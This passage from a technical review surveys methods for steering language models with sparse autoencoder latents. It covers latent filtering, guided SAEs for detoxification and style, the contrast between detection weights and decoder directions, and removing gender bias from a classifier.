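The paper claims that filtering the latents improves scores two- to threefold, measured against the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with the unfiltered repeat, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Each concept in the test came with one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept. The filtered scores therefore average over fewer and possibly easier concepts, while LoRA and prompting were scored on all of them. The results are good evidence that the output score identifies latents that steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept, such as French cities, may find that no suitable latent passes the filter.

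Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, also selected latents by their effect on the output, measured as how much raising a latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They report that this gave steering scores 52.5% higher on average than selecting by the output score. They first compared 90 SAEs and found that those with more accurate automatic descriptions tended only weakly to steer better (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.30). If there are no ties, the SAE with the better descriptions also steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared among latents selected by their effect.

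Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found less need for such a filter. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They scored each match by how well one could predict the tag from the share of tokens on which the latent fired. They kept only a small share of the latents, chosen by output score, and then the best 50 of the remaining pairs. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

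The apparent conflict with the AxBench result, that choosing latents by label doesn't help, may come from how the pairs of concepts and latents were selected. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best pairs from a whole forum, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on AxBench's fixed list. The newer result shows that some well-matched latents steer well, but not that a given concept has one. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for products.

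### Steering with guided latents

The guided SAE of Härle and colleagues reserves a latent for each labelled concept, which avoids the search. They steered Llama-3-8B by adding the reserved latent's decoder direction to the activation vector, after rescaling the direction to that vector's length and multiplying it by a chosen strength. They aimed to reduce toxicity, make the style more Shakespearean and reduce the output of private data.

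The success rate is the average of two scores, one from a classifier for the concept and one from a language model that rates grammar and coherence. The table also includes DiffVec, a steering vector computed from labelled examples without an SAE.

| Method | Toxicity | Style | Toxicity and style together | Privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
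| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided SAE beat the ordinary one by 0.03 on toxicity, 0.08 on style and 0.06 on privacy. The unsteered model already scores 0.89 on toxicity, which leaves little room for improvement. DiffVec scored within 0.01 of the guided SAE on toxicity and matched it on the combined task. The gains on style and privacy are more substantial. The ordinary SAE improved on the unsteered model by 0.06 on both tasks, while the guided SAE improved on it by 0.14 on style and 0.12 on privacy.

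These figures aren't comparable with AxBench scores because the success rate is an ordinary average, so a perfectly fluent text that fails completely on the concept still scores 0.5. Härle and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of outputs, and report that it generally chose those from the guided SAE. They attribute the improvement to adjusting the strength of steering to how strongly the concept is already present. But their method adjusts the strength this way only when it steers several concepts at once, so this can't explain the separate results for toxicity and style.

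### From detection weights to a steering vector

A weighted set gives a weighted sum of decoder directions, $v = \sum_{i\in S} w_i d_i$. The detector's weights are usually the wrong ones to use in this sum, because a detection weight can serve to correct the evidence from another latent.

Suppose activation vectors have two dimensions, and two latents have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first latent responds to French cities and to travel writing, while the second responds only to travel writing. Half the texts about French cities are travel writing, and so are half of all other texts.

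| Text | First latent | Second latent | First minus second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| travel writing only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| French city only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French city and travel writing | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the four kinds of text are equally common, the two latents have a correlation of 0.71. A weighted sum of the latents, with weights of 1 and −1, detects French cities perfectly, because subtracting the second latent removes the effect of travel writing on the first.

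A travel article about Norway has the activation vector (1, 1). Adding the first decoder direction gives (2, 1), the vector of a travel article about a French city. Adding the detection weights, (1, −1), instead gives (2, 0). This adds the French city but also removes the travel writing, and none of the four kinds of text has that vector. The detector's score rises from 0 to 2 with the detection weights but only from 0 to 1 with the decoder direction, so a builder who judged steering by that score would choose the wrong vector.

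The difference between average activations gives the right weights here. The averages are (1.5, 0.5) for texts about French cities and (0.5, 0.5) for the others, so the difference is (1, 0). Multiplying the detection weights by the covariance matrix of the latents gives the same direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

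In a 2014 paper on brain recordings, Haufe and colleagues explained this difference between detecting a signal and describing it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite that paper as a reason to treat a latent's decoder direction, rather than its encoder direction, as its representation of a concept.

A mean difference can include properties other than the concept. If most of the texts about French cities were travel writing and most of the others were not, the difference would include the second latent, and steering would add travel writing too. Good negatives therefore matter as much for steering as for detection.

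Many steering methods weight latents by their average activations, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes as an extension of the same method for raw activations. In AxBench, the mean difference of the raw activations steered more than twice as well as the dense probe, although the two detected concepts equally well. This result doesn't always hold, as the next experiment shows.

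### Adding neighbouring latents

When an SAE splits a concept across several latents, ranking by mean difference may put some of them near the top and others far down. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover the low-ranked ones. Their method takes the highest-ranked latents as a core and adds each one's neighbours, which are the latents in a larger pool with the most similar decoder directions. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by its cosine similarity to the closest core latent, so less similar neighbours count for less.

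The usual ranking of latents can be improved. Steering success generally rose quickly with the number of latents, then levelled off or fell. With 100 latents, replacing the lower-ranked half with latents drawn at random from further down the ranking sometimes gave better results than using the top 100.

They then added neighbours to four existing selection methods and tested them on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The three tasks were making the text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and controlling how the model handles conflicts between what it learned in training and what the prompt says. Success rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, averaging 1.4. With five runs each, 17 of the gains were statistically significant at the lenient threshold of $p < 0.1$. Fluency hardly changed. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

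Adding random latents from the pool to the core did worse than the original selection, as did using ten times as many latents, so similarity seems to help. But the sets are hard to interpret. In one selection, the top five latents for detoxification included some described as concerning artistic self-expression and medical test results. One neighbour's description was about programming errors.

In the same experiments, a dense probe's direction steered better than the mean difference of the raw activations in four of the six combinations of model and task. On Gemma-2-2B's conflict task, however, the probe's direction raised success only from 41% to 42%, while the mean difference raised it to 60%. Detection weights can therefore steer well in practice, but the builder has to test them.

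### Removing a set of latents from a biased classifier

Removing a concept is simpler than adding one because it needs no steering weights. Zeroing the latents in a set $S$ subtracts $\sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i$, so each latent's current activation $z_i$ determines how much of its decoder direction $d_i$ is removed.

The best-known early example is an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained a classifier to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses' using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender.

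They looked for latents that affected the classifier's answer, using SAEs on several parts of the model. The effect of zeroing latent $i$ is

$$m(x \mid z_i = 0) - m(x),$$

where $m$ measures the classifier's error on the correct label. Computing this separately for every latent would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients. This produced 67 latents. After reading texts on which each one fired and checking which output tokens it affected, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

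They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Of the four combinations of gender and profession, the worst group is the one whose profession the classifier identifies least accurately.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
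|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. Removing the latents and retraining on the same biased data made it almost as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose them. The experiment is strong evidence that the removed latents carried the gender information the classifier used. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are needed to correct the classifier, since deleting gendered words later worked well too.

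*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the procedure with SAEs specialised for the subject and reported a further improvement. But it chose the latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, so it lost the original method's main advantage of not needing labelled balanced data.

### A tree as a condition for intervening

A decision tree doesn't provide a direction to add to the model's activations. Its thresholds show which changes to the latents would alter its output, but there may be several. For a text on which none of the three latents fires, raising either the Paris latent alone or the France and cities latents together would change the French-city tree's output to "yes". The first change would probably make the model write about Paris and the second about French cities in general, and the tree provides no basis for choosing between them.

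A tree can provide a condition for intervening. Suppose a builder wants a model to stop discussing French cities and has a steering vector for this. Applying the vector to every text would risk damaging all of them. If the builder applies it only when the tree accepts the text, then based on the French-city figures, it would affect 5% of the other texts and miss 12% of the texts about French cities. The model writes one token at a time, so the tree can use only the highest activations so far, and it may not accept a text until the model has already written a paragraph about Lyon.

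*SteerAct* (2026), a method for robots, separates when to change the model's activations from which direction to change them in. During a task, it compares the recent activations of selected latents with those from earlier successes and failures. This comparison determines whether it intervenes and how strongly, and the activations are then changed along the latents' decoder directions. A decision tree could replace the comparison, but the tree and the directions would need separate tests, because well-timed interventions won't help if the directions don't change the concept.
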